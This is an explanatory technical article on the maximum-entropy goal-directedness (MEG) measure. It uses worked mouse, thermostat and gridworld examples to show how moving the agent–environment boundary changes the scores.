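# How maximum-entropy goal-directedness scores change when the line between agent and environment is moved

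## What does maximum-entropy goal-directedness measure?

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a hypothesised goal predicts a system's behaviour than a random guess does. A mouse that reliably heads for the cheese scores high for the goal of obtaining cheese, and a mouse that wanders about scores near zero. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They had a practical motive, since many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals, and a philosophical one, since pursuing goals is a large part of what people mean by agency.

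To compute the score, one must first decide which of the system's variables belong to the agent and which to its environment. The choice looks obvious for a mouse in a maze but less so for a thermostat, where the agent could be the switch alone, the switch and the heater, or the whole heated room. Moving the boundary can change the score even when the physical behaviour stays the same, and it takes care to work out when such a change reflects anything real.

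### Goals as predictions

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is an attempt to measure how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that we can predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He held that any system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. The stance works on people almost all the time, on chess computers, and, in a degenerate way, on a thermostat, which we can expect to switch off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett disqualified a lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing, so predicting that it will stay put by supposing it thinks it is at the centre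 of the civilised world and wants to remain there adds no predictive power. On his view, an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

### The mouse as a causal model

MacDermott and colleagues explain their measure with a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese is to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not. Three variables describe the episode: $S$ for the cheese's position, $D$ for the mouse's movement and $T$ for whether the mouse gets the cheese.

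A causal Bayesian network consists of a graph of such variables and a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops, and a variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Here the arrows run from $S$ to $D$ and from both $S$ and $D$ to $T$, so the probability of any complete course of events is $P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(T \mid S, D)$. Because the network is causal, it also specifies what happens when someone intervenes on a variable. If an experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it on the left, the factor $P(D \mid S)$ drops out of the product and the other two stay the same.

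So far nothing in the model marks the mouse as an agent, since $D$ has probabilities just as $S$ and $T$ do. To hypothesise that the mouse has a goal, an analyst designates $D$ as a decision variable, which represents the agent's choice, and $T$ as the target variable, which the goal is about. The analyst then adds a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome of the target, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The result is a causal influence diagram. In these diagrams, the parents of a decision are its observations, the information available when the decision is made (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021, *Agent Incentives*). Because $S$ is a parent of $D$, the modelled mouse knows where the cheese is when it chooses its move; without that arrow, it would not.

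A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each decision for each value of the decision's parents, so it replaces $P(D \mid S)$. A mouse that reaches the cheese with probability $p$ has an expected utility of $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$.

### From a goal to a prediction

Definite predictions about an agent's behavior require knowing both its goal and how competently it pursues that goal. If the hypothesis that an agent wants cheese allowed only perfect pursuit, a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each attainable expected utility $u$, they take the most random policy that attains exactly $u$.

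Entropy is the yardstick of randomness. A single choice among options with probabilities $p_i$ has the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. A fair choice between two options carries $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, an 80/20 choice carries 0.500, and a certain choice carries none. Where there are several decisions, written together as $\mathbf{D}$, one adds up the expected entropy of each decision given its parents:

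$$H_\pi(\mathbf{D} \,\|\, \mathbf{Pa}_{\mathbf{D}}) = -\sum_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ln \pi(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)\big]$$

Definition 3.1 of the paper then collects the maximum-entropy policies for a utility function $U$, one level of expected utility at a time, and pools them over all attainable levels:

$$\Pi_{U,u}^{\text{maxent}} = \underset{\pi \,:\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = u}{\arg\max}\; H_\pi(\mathbf{D} \,\|\, \mathbf{Pa}_{\mathbf{D}}), \qquad \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}} = \bigcup_u \Pi_{U,u}^{\text{maxent}}$$

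The measure uses the most random policy so that the prediction depends on the goal, a level of competence, and as little else as possible. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a second justification: if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the highest-entropy distribution minimises the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss. Gleave and Toyer also note that this form of entropy, which they call causal entropy, conditions at each step only on information the agent has by then, so a forecast of the mouse's first move should not use what it smells after the second.

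For a single decision, a maximum-entropy policy chooses each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U])$, where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. The policy is uniformly random when $\beta = 0$. It picks the best option more reliably as $\beta$ grows, and favours the worst option when $\beta$ is negative.

Definition 3.2 gives the score itself:

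$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The score is the highest average log-probability that any maximum-entropy policy gives to what the system actually does, minus the log-probability that a uniform guess would give. Here $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at decision $D$. The average covers only the situations that the system's own behaviour leads to, so, as MacDermott and colleagues concede, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference sends them into different parts of the environment.

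### The mouse's score

A mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Each maximum-entropy policy for this goal reaches the cheese with some probability $q$, which is the same whichever side the cheese is on. The policy's average log-probability for the real mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln q + 0.2 \ln(1 - q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.8$.

| Success rate $q$ of the model | $\beta$ | Average log-probability | Gain over a uniform guess |
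|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.203 | −0.592 | 0.101 |
| 0.70 | 0.424 | −0.526 | 0.167 |
| 0.80 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.90 | 1.099 | −0.545 | 0.148 |
| 0.99 | 2.298 | −0.929 | −0.236 |

The maximum is at $q = 0.8$, where $\beta = \ln 2$. The score is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. The paper labels this best-fitting policy 0.8, which is its success rate; with utilities of +1 and −1, its expected utility is 0.6. Overconfident models score worse because they assign too little probability to the mouse's occasional wrong turns. For a mouse that never takes a wrong turn, the best model has infinite $\beta$ and predicts every move with certainty, so the score is 0 − (−0.693) = 0.693 nats.

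The score measures only how well the goal predicts the agent's behavior. An observer could perfectly forecast a mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, after a few trials. But that mouse gets the cheese only half the time, so no maximum-entropy policy for cheese predicts its turns better than a coin toss, and its score for cheese is zero. Another mouse always succeeds when the cheese is on the left and succeeds 60% of the time when it is on the right. Its average success rate is 0.8, and it scores 0.193, the same as a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on either side, because a desire for cheese gives no reason to expect a weakness on one side.

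MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A score of 0.193 nats is then fairly weak evidence. A typical trial multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 1.21, so it takes about 24 independent trials to multiply them by 100. With the perfect mouse, each trial doubles the odds, so seven trials are enough.

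When there are several decisions, the same formula applies, with one sum over all of them and a single value of $\beta$. In the paper's longer example, the cheese is further away, and the mouse twice smells its direction and twice moves. The calculation is simplest in a Markov decision process, a model in which each decision has the full current state as its parent. It works backwards from the last decision, where the value of an option is its expected utility. At earlier decisions, the value also includes a softened maximum of the values available later. The policy then chooses options with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot \text{value})$. As $\beta$ rises, the quality of the prediction changes at a rate equal to the system's expected utility minus the model's, so for an imperfect agent the search for the best $\beta$ stops where the two utilities are equal. The analyst must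 be able to try out other policies in the environment, because a record of past behaviour doesn't show how much utility the alternatives would have achieved.

### When only the target is known

Often nobody knows the utility function. One might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences without having any idea in which direction. Definition 4.4 covers this case. The analyst names the decisions $\mathbf{D}$ and a set of target variables $\mathbf{T}$, considers every utility function over the targets, and keeps the highest score:

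$$\text{MEG}_{\mathbf{T}}(\mathbf{D}) = \max_{U : \text{dom}(\mathbf{T}) \to \mathbb{R}} \text{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $P(\mathbf{D} \mid \mathbf{Pa}_{\mathbf{D}})$. With the cheese as the only target, there are only three utility functions to search through, up to rescaling: one that favours cheese, one that favours its absence, and one that is indifferent. The 0.8 mouse therefore scores 0.193 again.

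Adding a variable to the targets can never lower this score, since every utility function over the smaller set is still available over the larger one, and it can raise the score a good deal. MacDermott and colleagues mention agents that take an instruction as part of their input. Imagine a mouse that hears "fetch" or "avoid" with equal probability and always obeys. It ends up with the cheese half the time, and with the cheese as the only target it scores zero. Once the instruction joins the cheese among the targets, a utility function can reward the match between the two, and the score jumps to 0.693. The mouse affects only one of the two targets, and that suffices, for the definition does not require every target to lie downstream of the decision. (A further theorem concerns targets in a chain: an intermediate variable that carries all of a decision's influence on some later goal yields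 at least as high a score as that goal.)

### Scale, bounds and influence

Utilities have no natural unit, so a goal-directedness score should not change when all the utilities are doubled. By Proposition 3.1, replacing $U$ by $aU + b$, for any nonzero $a$, leaves the MEG score unchanged because the set of maximum-entropy policies stays the same. MEG builds on maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a utility function from behaviour. If a known utility function is simply plugged into that method, the result depends on the units. MacDermott and colleagues report that doubling the utilities then moves the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, figures that match the mouse that always reaches the cheese. For the 0.8 mouse, the same doubling would make the prediction worse, from −0.527 to −0.818. MEG removes this dependence on units by searching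 over $\beta$.

The factor $a$ may be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.193, the same as one that finds it 80% of the time. A mouse that never touches the cheese scores 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues argue that the score reflects how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as hard to explain by accident as consistent success. A footnote in the paper gives a signed variant, which multiplies the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than a uniformly random one. Under this variant, the mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.193. The sign only helps when the utility function is known, because a search over every utility function on the target can always find one that rewards avoidance, which makes the score positive again.

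Proposition 3.2 sets the limits. The score is never negative, since the uniform policy always belongs to the maximum-entropy set and the best member cannot do worse than it. The ceiling is the sum over decisions of the logarithm of the number of options:

$$0 \le \text{MEG}_U(\pi) \le \sum_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \ln |\text{dom}(D)|$$

The maximum score is 0.693 nats for one binary decision and 6.93 for ten. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A policy that always achieves an easy goal scores below the maximum. For example, if the mouse had three exits and two led to cheese, a mouse that always reached cheese would score only $\ln 3 - \ln 2 = 0.405$, because we couldn't predict from the goal which of the two good exits it would take. Scores depend on the number of decisions as well as the agent's skill, so raw scores are not directly comparable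 between systems with different numbers of decisions.

By Proposition 3.3, a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If its decisions have no effect on the utility, every policy achieves the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, so it is the only prediction available. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that, in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. Zero is then both the highest and the lowest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This would be a serious defect in a measure that only checked whether behaviour was optimal, but MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a random guess does, and without cheese no improvement is possible. Zero therefore seems right if the score is a quantity of evidence.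 Their example of a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns scores zero for the same reason.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that the result depends on how one formalises the situation. If Dennett's lectern has only one option in the model, staying put, its maximum score is $\ln 1 = 0$. If it has two options, "stay" and "move", and the target is the lectern's position, the lectern always stays and gets the maximum score of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Dennett dismissed the lectern by comparing the prediction that it would stay with what everyone already knew, whereas MEG compares that prediction with a uniform guess over the options the analyst listed.

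### The choice of variables

MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations of their measure. Given a rich enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. The mouse that always turns right, for example, scores zero for cheese and 0.693 for turning right. For the same reason, they remark, we would learn little from a language model's score with respect to the text it outputs. Their remedy is to choose targets that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment. But if a system pursues something that nobody thought to include, its score will be misleadingly low.

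The score also depends on how finely the variables are divided. Suppose the mouse has four options, running or walking in either direction, and always runs to the cheese. If the target is only whether it gets the cheese, it scores 0.693 out of a possible 1.386, because wanting cheese does not predict whether it will run or walk. If the target also includes the time of arrival, the same behavior scores the full 1.386.

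For reasons like these, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it models, and cannot be called objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, argues that the same relativity is an advantage, because anyone who attributes a goal must state the candidate objective openly. MacDermott and colleagues' own position is more modest than either. They write that MEG measures "what *evidence* a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness", and that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

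## What changes in the calculation when a variable is moved from environment to agent?

Moving a variable into the agent changes the set of alternative policies that the calculation compares the system with, but not the system's behavior or the utility it earns. For a single decision, and for any Markov decision process, this follows from a formula short enough to work by hand.

### Redrawing and rebuilding

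An analyst studying a mouse that finds cheese by smell can redraw the boundary by treating the nose as part of the mouse or as part of the environment that supplies the mouse with information. The mouse runs to the same places either way. Giving the mouse a sharper nose, however, rebuilds it. The mouse then finds the cheese more often, and a change in its score reflects a change in the animal.

Redrawing the line between agent and environment in the causal model keeps the joint probability of all the variables the same, so the expected value of any utility function over them also stays the same. Rebuilding the system changes at least one of the factors that make up that probability, such as how often the nose is right.

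The same distinction comes up in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Programs that learn video games from the screen often shrink the image first. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step can be treated as part of the environment or part of the agent. Many learning algorithms behave identically under both descriptions, but the optimal value function, which gives the best future reward obtainable after each action in each state, generally differs. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and a learner that cannot tell them apart and estimates 0.5 for both. If this limitation is treated as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and the estimate is exactly right, but if it is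 treated as part of the agent, there are two situations and the estimate is wrong in both. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the first description and only −0.5 under the second, even though the learner gets 0.5 on average either way because there is only one action to take.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour depends on where one draws the agent's borders. A goal-directed system brings many possible starting states to the same end, so its entropy falls, and the information about where it started must go somewhere outside the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. With MEG, one can calculate how much a given change of frame matters. MacDermott and colleagues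 do not score one system under several boundaries, so the figures from here on are new calculations from their published definitions, using natural logarithms.

### Four ways to move a variable

Suppose the mouse's nose points to the correct side 80% of the time and the mouse always goes where its nose points, so it gets the cheese 80% of the time. The cheese's position is $S$, the nose's reading is $N$, the move is $D$, and the outcome, cheese or no cheese, is $T$. The analyst first treats the move as the only decision and the nose's reading as its only observation.

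The analyst can add the nose to the agent by treating its reading $N$ as a decision. $N$ then gets its own policy, $\pi(N \mid S)$, and its own term in the score. The score now depends on whether the nose's readings and the mouse's moves are both what one would expect from something that wants cheese.

The analyst can instead sum the nose out, which means averaging over its readings and scoring only what the nose and the mouse do together:

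$$P(D \mid S) = \sum_{N} P(D \mid N)\,P(N \mid S)$$

Moving the nose into the agent removes it from the model as a separate variable. The animal in the new model observes the cheese directly and goes the right way 80% of the time.

Redrawing the line can also change what the mouse is modelled as observing when it moves. If the analyst draws an extra arrow from the cheese to the move, the real mouse still just follows its nose, but the model now allows for other mice that look at the cheese and ignore a false scent. Deleting an arrow is safe only if the system doesn't use it. If the analyst cut the arrow from the nose to the move, the model would wrongly predict that the real mouse finds the cheese half the time.

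Finally, the analyst can move the target itself into the agent by counting the outcome $T$ as one of the agent's decisions. Normally, the positions of the mouse and the cheese determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. Once the outcome is a decision, the alternatives include agents that get the cheese wherever they walk.

### The ceiling minus an entropy

For a known utility function, one can work out what these moves do to the score without searching for the best $\beta$ each time. In a single decision, the maximum-entropy policy is

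$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{Z_\beta(s)}$$

where $Z_\beta(s)$ is the sum of the numerators over all the options, and $s$ stands for whatever the decision observes. Take logarithms and average over what the real system, with policy $\pi$, does:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln \pi_\beta(D \mid S)] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}[\ln Z_\beta(S)]$$

The last term does not depend on the system's choices, because the decision cannot affect the observation it is based on. So any two policies with equal expected utility have the same average log-probability under $\pi_\beta$.

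One policy to which this applies is $\pi_\beta$ itself. The average log-probability that $\pi_\beta$ gives to its own choices is minus its entropy. The search for the best $\beta$ stops where the model's expected utility equals the system's, so at the best fit the model predicts the system exactly as well as it predicts itself, and

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \sum_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \ln |\text{dom}(D)| - H^*(u), \qquad u = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$$

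where $H^*(u)$ is the entropy of the most random policy whose expected utility is $u$. The score is the ceiling minus that entropy.

In a Markov decision process, the argument runs through the recursion that defines the soft value $Q_t$ of each option at step $t$. Write $V_t(s) = \ln \sum_d \exp(\beta Q_t(d \mid s))$, with $V$ equal to zero after the last step. Then

$$\ln \pi_{\beta,t}(d_t \mid s_t) = \beta Q_t(d_t \mid s_t) - V_t(s_t), \qquad \beta Q_t(d_t \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\beta U_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \,\big|\, d_t, s_t\big]$$

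If we sum these over all the steps and average over the system's behaviour, every $V$ after the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves $\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}[V_1(S_1)]$. The agent has no influence on its first state, so again only the expected utility matters and the same formula follows. For a perfect agent the best $\beta$ is infinite, and the formula holds as a limit.

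For a mouse that observes the cheese and reaches it 80% of the time, the most random policy with the same success rate has an entropy of 0.500 nats. The score is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193, as before. The score doesn't depend on the mouse's own entropy, so the mouse with a weakness on the right gets the same score, although its entropy is only 0.337 nats.

One can therefore read the score as the amount of randomness an agent must give up to do as well as the system. Moving the boundary doesn't change $u$, so it can change the score only by changing the number of options or how random an equally successful policy can be, both of which depend on the alternatives the model allows. When the analyst specifies only a target, they apply the formula to each candidate utility function and take the highest result as the score.

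An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues fits this reading. They used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. When they widened the goal from one square to two and then three, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 21.4 to 16.8 nats. A wider goal is easier to reach, so an agent can move more randomly and still do as well as possible. With four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9. (They were comparing different tasks, so this was a rebuilding.)

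### Does a better performance always score higher?

A reader might worry that MEG compares a system only with policies exactly as competent as it is. They might also worry that a policy is sure to reach the ceiling only when it is the unique best or worst one, so a nearly optimal policy might score much lower or higher than an optimal one.

Both points follow from the derivation for single decisions and Markov decision processes. For any fixed $\beta$, the model's predictive gain is linear in the system's expected utility, with slope $\beta$. The score is the maximum of these lines at each level of utility, so it is a convex curve whose slope at any point is the best-fitting $\beta$. That slope is zero where the system does as well as a uniformly random policy, positive above that level and negative below it. So once a system is above the random level, doing better always raises its score.

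For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the slope of the score with respect to expected utility is $\ln 2$, so raising expected utility by 0.01 adds about 0.007 nats. The score doesn't jump near its maximum either. A mouse that succeeds 99% of the time scores 0.637 nats, and a perfect one scores 0.693.

In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues also scored policies that make a random move with probability $\varepsilon$ and the best move otherwise. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 nats at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.8, then rose slightly to 0.008 at 0.9.

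It seems right that uniqueness should matter. If an agent doesn't care about anything, every policy is optimal for it, and we would not want to give every policy the maximum score.

### One mouse under six boundaries

The mouse with the unreliable nose behaves the same way in every row of this table, with a success rate of 0.8. The normalised score, which is not part of the published definition, is the score divided by its ceiling.

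| Boundary | Ceiling | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the move is a decision, and it observes the nose | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| Only the move is a decision, and it observes the nose and the cheese | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.28 |
| Nose summed out | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.28 |
| Nose added as a decision, and the move observes the nose | 1.386 | 0.736 | 0.53 |
| Nose added as a decision, and the move observes the nose and the cheese | 1.386 | 0.193 | 0.14 |
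| Outcome added as a decision, and the move observes the nose | 1.386 | 0.193 | 0.14 |

In the first row, the modelled mouse has only smell to guide it, so its best policy is to follow the smell, which gets it the cheese 80% of the time. No other policy does as well, so the score is at its maximum. If the modelled mouse can also see the cheese, it could succeed every time, so the same 80% is mediocre and the score drops to 0.193.

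Treating the nose as a decision raises the maximum score to 1.386 because the nose also has two options. If the move observes only the nose, the nose has to be fairly reliable for the mouse to do well, so its readings count as evidence of the goal. If the move also observes the cheese directly, the most random successful agent chooses its nose readings at random and bases its move on the cheese, so the nose adds nothing to the score.

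In the last row, the most random equally successful agent moves at random and then still gets the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse's habit of following its nose therefore adds nothing to the score, though it gave the maximum score in the first row. So adding a variable as a decision can lower a score as well as raise it.

Moving the target variable into the agent can also credit the agent with something its environment does. Suppose a mouse wanders at random over a floor covered in cheese. If only its moves count as decisions, it scores zero, because it gets cheese whatever it does. The score rises to 0.693 when the outcome counts as a decision, because the mouse always gets cheese when, in the model, it could have gotten none.

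### Summing out a noisy channel

The drop in score from the first row of the table to the third illustrates a general result. Suppose a single decision is based on the output of a noisy channel, whose input is the state of the world. Summing out the channel cannot raise the score for a known utility function if the decision keeps the same options and the channel affects utility only through the decision.

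To prove it, take any policy $\sigma(D \mid N)$ that reads the channel's output. Together with the channel, it induces a policy that reads the world directly:

$$\pi_\sigma(d \mid s) = \sum_n P(n \mid s)\,\sigma(d \mid n)$$

The two policies produce the same joint distribution of $S$ and $D$. Since the channel affects the utility only through $D$, their expected utilities are equal. The induced policy is also at least as random:

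$$H(D \mid S) \;\ge\; H(D \mid S, N) \;=\; H(D \mid N)$$

The inequality holds because learning the nose's reading cannot, on average, make the move harder to predict. The equality holds because the cheese's position doesn't help predict the move once we know the reading.

Let $\sigma$ be the most random policy that does as well as the system. Once the nose is removed from the model, some equally successful policy has at least as much entropy as $\sigma$, and others may have more. So $H^*(u)$ stays the same or rises, and because the ceiling is unchanged, the score stays the same or falls. The score stays the same if the channel is a perfect relay, since reading the relay is then as good as reading the world.

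The mouse's score falls from 0.693 to 0.193. Summing out the nose adds alternative policies that observe the cheese without error, and the mouse does worse than these. Errors that counted as noise in the environment under the first boundary count as the agent's own under the third.

Both provisos are necessary. Suppose a mouse always chooses the right direction, its legs then always run, and only a running mouse reaches the cheese before it is gone. If the analyst scores the choice of direction, there are two options and the score is 0.693. If the analyst sums out that choice and scores what the legs do, there are four options, because the legs can run or walk in either direction. Only one of the four gets the mouse to the cheese in time, and the score is 1.386.

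The result also fails on the output side of a decision, even when the number of options stays the same. Suppose a mouse's legs carry it left whatever it chooses, and the hypothesised goal is to end up on the left. The choice scores zero because it has no influence on the outcome. If we sum out the choice and score the legs' movement instead, the score is 0.693, because the combined system always goes left even though the model allows it to go right. Moving jammed legs inside the boundary can therefore make the mouse look more goal-directed, whereas moving a faulty nose inside can only make it look less so.

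### Chains of copies

If the mouse has a perfect nose, it scores 0.693 nats when the nose is part of the environment. When the analyst adds the nose as a decision, and the nose is still the move's only observation, the score doubles to 1.386. If the nose's signal passes through further relays on its way to the legs, and each relay copies the one before it without error, each relay added as a decision contributes another 0.693 nats, so a chain of $n$ such binary decisions scores $n \ln 2$.

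The score reaches the ceiling here even though the goal does not determine how the chain encodes the message. The mouse would still reach the cheese every time if its nose pointed away from the cheese and it ran in the opposite direction to where its nose pointed. A chain of two decisions has two perfect codes, and a chain of $n$ has $2^{n-1}$, because any even number of links may invert the signal. The same kind of ambiguity kept the score below the ceiling for the mouse with two good exits.

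The difference is whether an agent can mix optimal policies without losing utility. A mouse can choose between two good exits by coin toss and still get the cheese every time, so the most random optimal policy tosses the coin. If a nose tossed a coin between two codes, the legs would sometimes go the wrong way. Later links cannot correct an earlier link's error, so any chain that always succeeds must use one fixed code. Each perfect code is therefore a zero-entropy policy, and all of them belong to the maximum-entropy set for that level of utility. Definition 3.2 takes the best predictor in the set, which is the code the system actually uses, and that code predicts every link with certainty.

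This does mean that the score is calculated with the right code, chosen after seeing the behaviour. A forecaster who knew only that the system wanted cheese and was perfectly competent would have a 50% chance of guessing the code for a chain of two.

The chain's score also depends on limits to what its later links can observe. If the move observes both the cheese and the perfect nose, an agent could get the cheese every time even with a nose that points at random. The entropy $H^*$ is then 0.693, and the score goes back to 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693.

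Once a link makes mistakes, the formula fails, because a chain whose later links have less information than its earlier ones is not a Markov decision process. Jiang notes that one can treat a partially observed problem as a Markov decision process by taking the whole history as the state. The formula then works for agents that remember everything they have observed and done, but the legs here have no access to what the nose observed. For the nose that is right 80% of the time, the most random pair of policies with the same success rate spreads the errors evenly, so that the nose is right 88.7% of the time and the mouse follows it 88.7% of the time. Their entropy is 0.704 nats, so the formula would give 1.386 − 0.704 = 0.682.

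The table's value of 0.736 comes from applying Definition 3.2 directly. In any maximum-entropy pair of this kind, each link is correct with the same probability $a$, and the average log-probability the pair assigns to the real mouse's behaviour is $1.8 \ln a + 0.2 \ln(1-a)$. This is highest at $a = 0.9$, so the best-fitting model gets the cheese 82% of the time, slightly more often than the real mouse. Equal utility no longer guarantees an equally good prediction, because it now matters which link the errors occur in.

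Scores need not add up exactly, even when the decisions are independent. Suppose two mice are in separate mazes, and one finds its cheese 90% of the time and the other 70%. Scored separately, they get 0.368 and 0.082, for a total of 0.450. Scored as one agent that wants both pieces of cheese equally, they get 0.385, because a single $\beta$ has to fit both mice, and the best-fitting value predicts that each succeeds 80% of the time.

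### Dividing by the ceiling

Dividing the score by its ceiling removes the growth along a perfect chain. The normalised score is 1 however many links the chain has, so splitting a perfect relay into more pieces doesn't make a system look more goal-directed. Normalising also gives some idea of whether a score is large. For example, an optimal CliffWorld policy's score of 37.8 nats is hard to interpret without knowing how many moves the agent makes and how many options it has at each one.

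But moving the boundary can also distort the normalised score. Suppose the analyst adds an ear twitch, which has no effect on the cheese, as a second binary decision. The most random successful agent twitches at random, so the perfect mouse's raw score stays at 0.693. But the maximum possible score doubles, which lowers the mouse's normalised score from 1 to 0.5.

Listing more options can push the normalised score the other way. Suppose the 0.8 mouse, which observes the cheese directly, can also stay where it is. Staying never gets it any cheese, and it never stays. The ceiling rises from 0.693 to $\ln 3 = 1.099$. The most random mouse with the same success rate now divides its failures equally between two useless options, so its entropy is 0.639 nats. The original mouse behaves as before, but its score rises from 0.193 to 0.460 and its normalised score from 0.28 to 0.42.

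## What happens to a thermostat's score when the heater and the room are counted as part of it?

A thermostat that always signals correctly scores 0.693 nats on its own. Counting the heater as part of it can lower or raise the score, depending on how the heater fails. If the room is counted too, a cellar with no heating can score as high as a room with a perfect thermostat.

### The thermostat as a causal model

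John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He granted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and chose the example because its simplicity makes clear what such an ascription involves. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, express a thermostat's goal as a "good set" of states, such as those in which the temperature is between 19 °C and 25 °C. They treat this set as the observer's choice, since no physical property of the device determines what should happen. In a MEG calculation, the analyst likewise supplies the goal by choosing the target and utility function.

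A thermostat's signal affects the temperature of the room, which affects the next signal, but a causal network can't contain loops. Virgo and colleagues avoid the loop by dividing time into steps, and this example needs only one step of an hour. At the start of the hour, the thermostat takes a reading, which is cold or warm with equal probability. It then sends an on or off signal, which switches the heater on or off. At the end of the hour, the room is comfortable if the heater was on after a cold reading or off after a warm one. Otherwise it is too cold or too hot.

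Suppose the signal is the only decision, the reading is its observation, and comfort is the target. Of the four deterministic policies, signalling on when the reading is cold and off when it is warm always makes the room comfortable. The reverse never does, and signalling always on or always off works half the time. The faultless thermostat follows the only policy that always succeeds, so it scores 0.693, the maximum for one binary choice. Over 24 such hours with independent readings, it would score 16.6.

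The same thermostat scores zero if the target is the state of the heater. The heater is on half the time, and a goal that concerns only the heater doesn't help predict which hours those will be. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that an agent has an incentive to control whatever lies between its decision and its goal, but may want those variables to take different values in different circumstances. In that case, it may not look directed at them.

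### A heater that obeys 90% of the time

Suppose that in one hour out of ten, at random, the heater does the opposite of what the thermostat signals. The thermostat alone still scores 0.693. A correct signal now leads to a comfortable room 90% of the time and an incorrect one 10% of the time, so signalling correctly is still the single best policy.

The thermostat's score doesn't depend on how often the heater follows its signal, as long as the rate isn't exactly one half. Random failures to follow the signal shrink the gap in expected utility between the right signal and the wrong one. This rescales the utilities, which leaves MEG unchanged. A thermostat that signals correctly only 90% of the time would score 0.368 whether its heater followed every signal or six in ten.

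Now let the analyst count the heater as part of the agent and sum out the signal. The decision is whether the heater is on, and its observation is the thermostat's reading. The combined device does the right thing 90% of the time. The most random policy with that success rate has an entropy of

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325,$$

so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The heater's lapses now count as the agent's own, as the nose's errors did for the mouse.

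| How often the heater obeys | Thermostat alone | Thermostat and heater, signal summed out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 70% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.693 | 0.368 |

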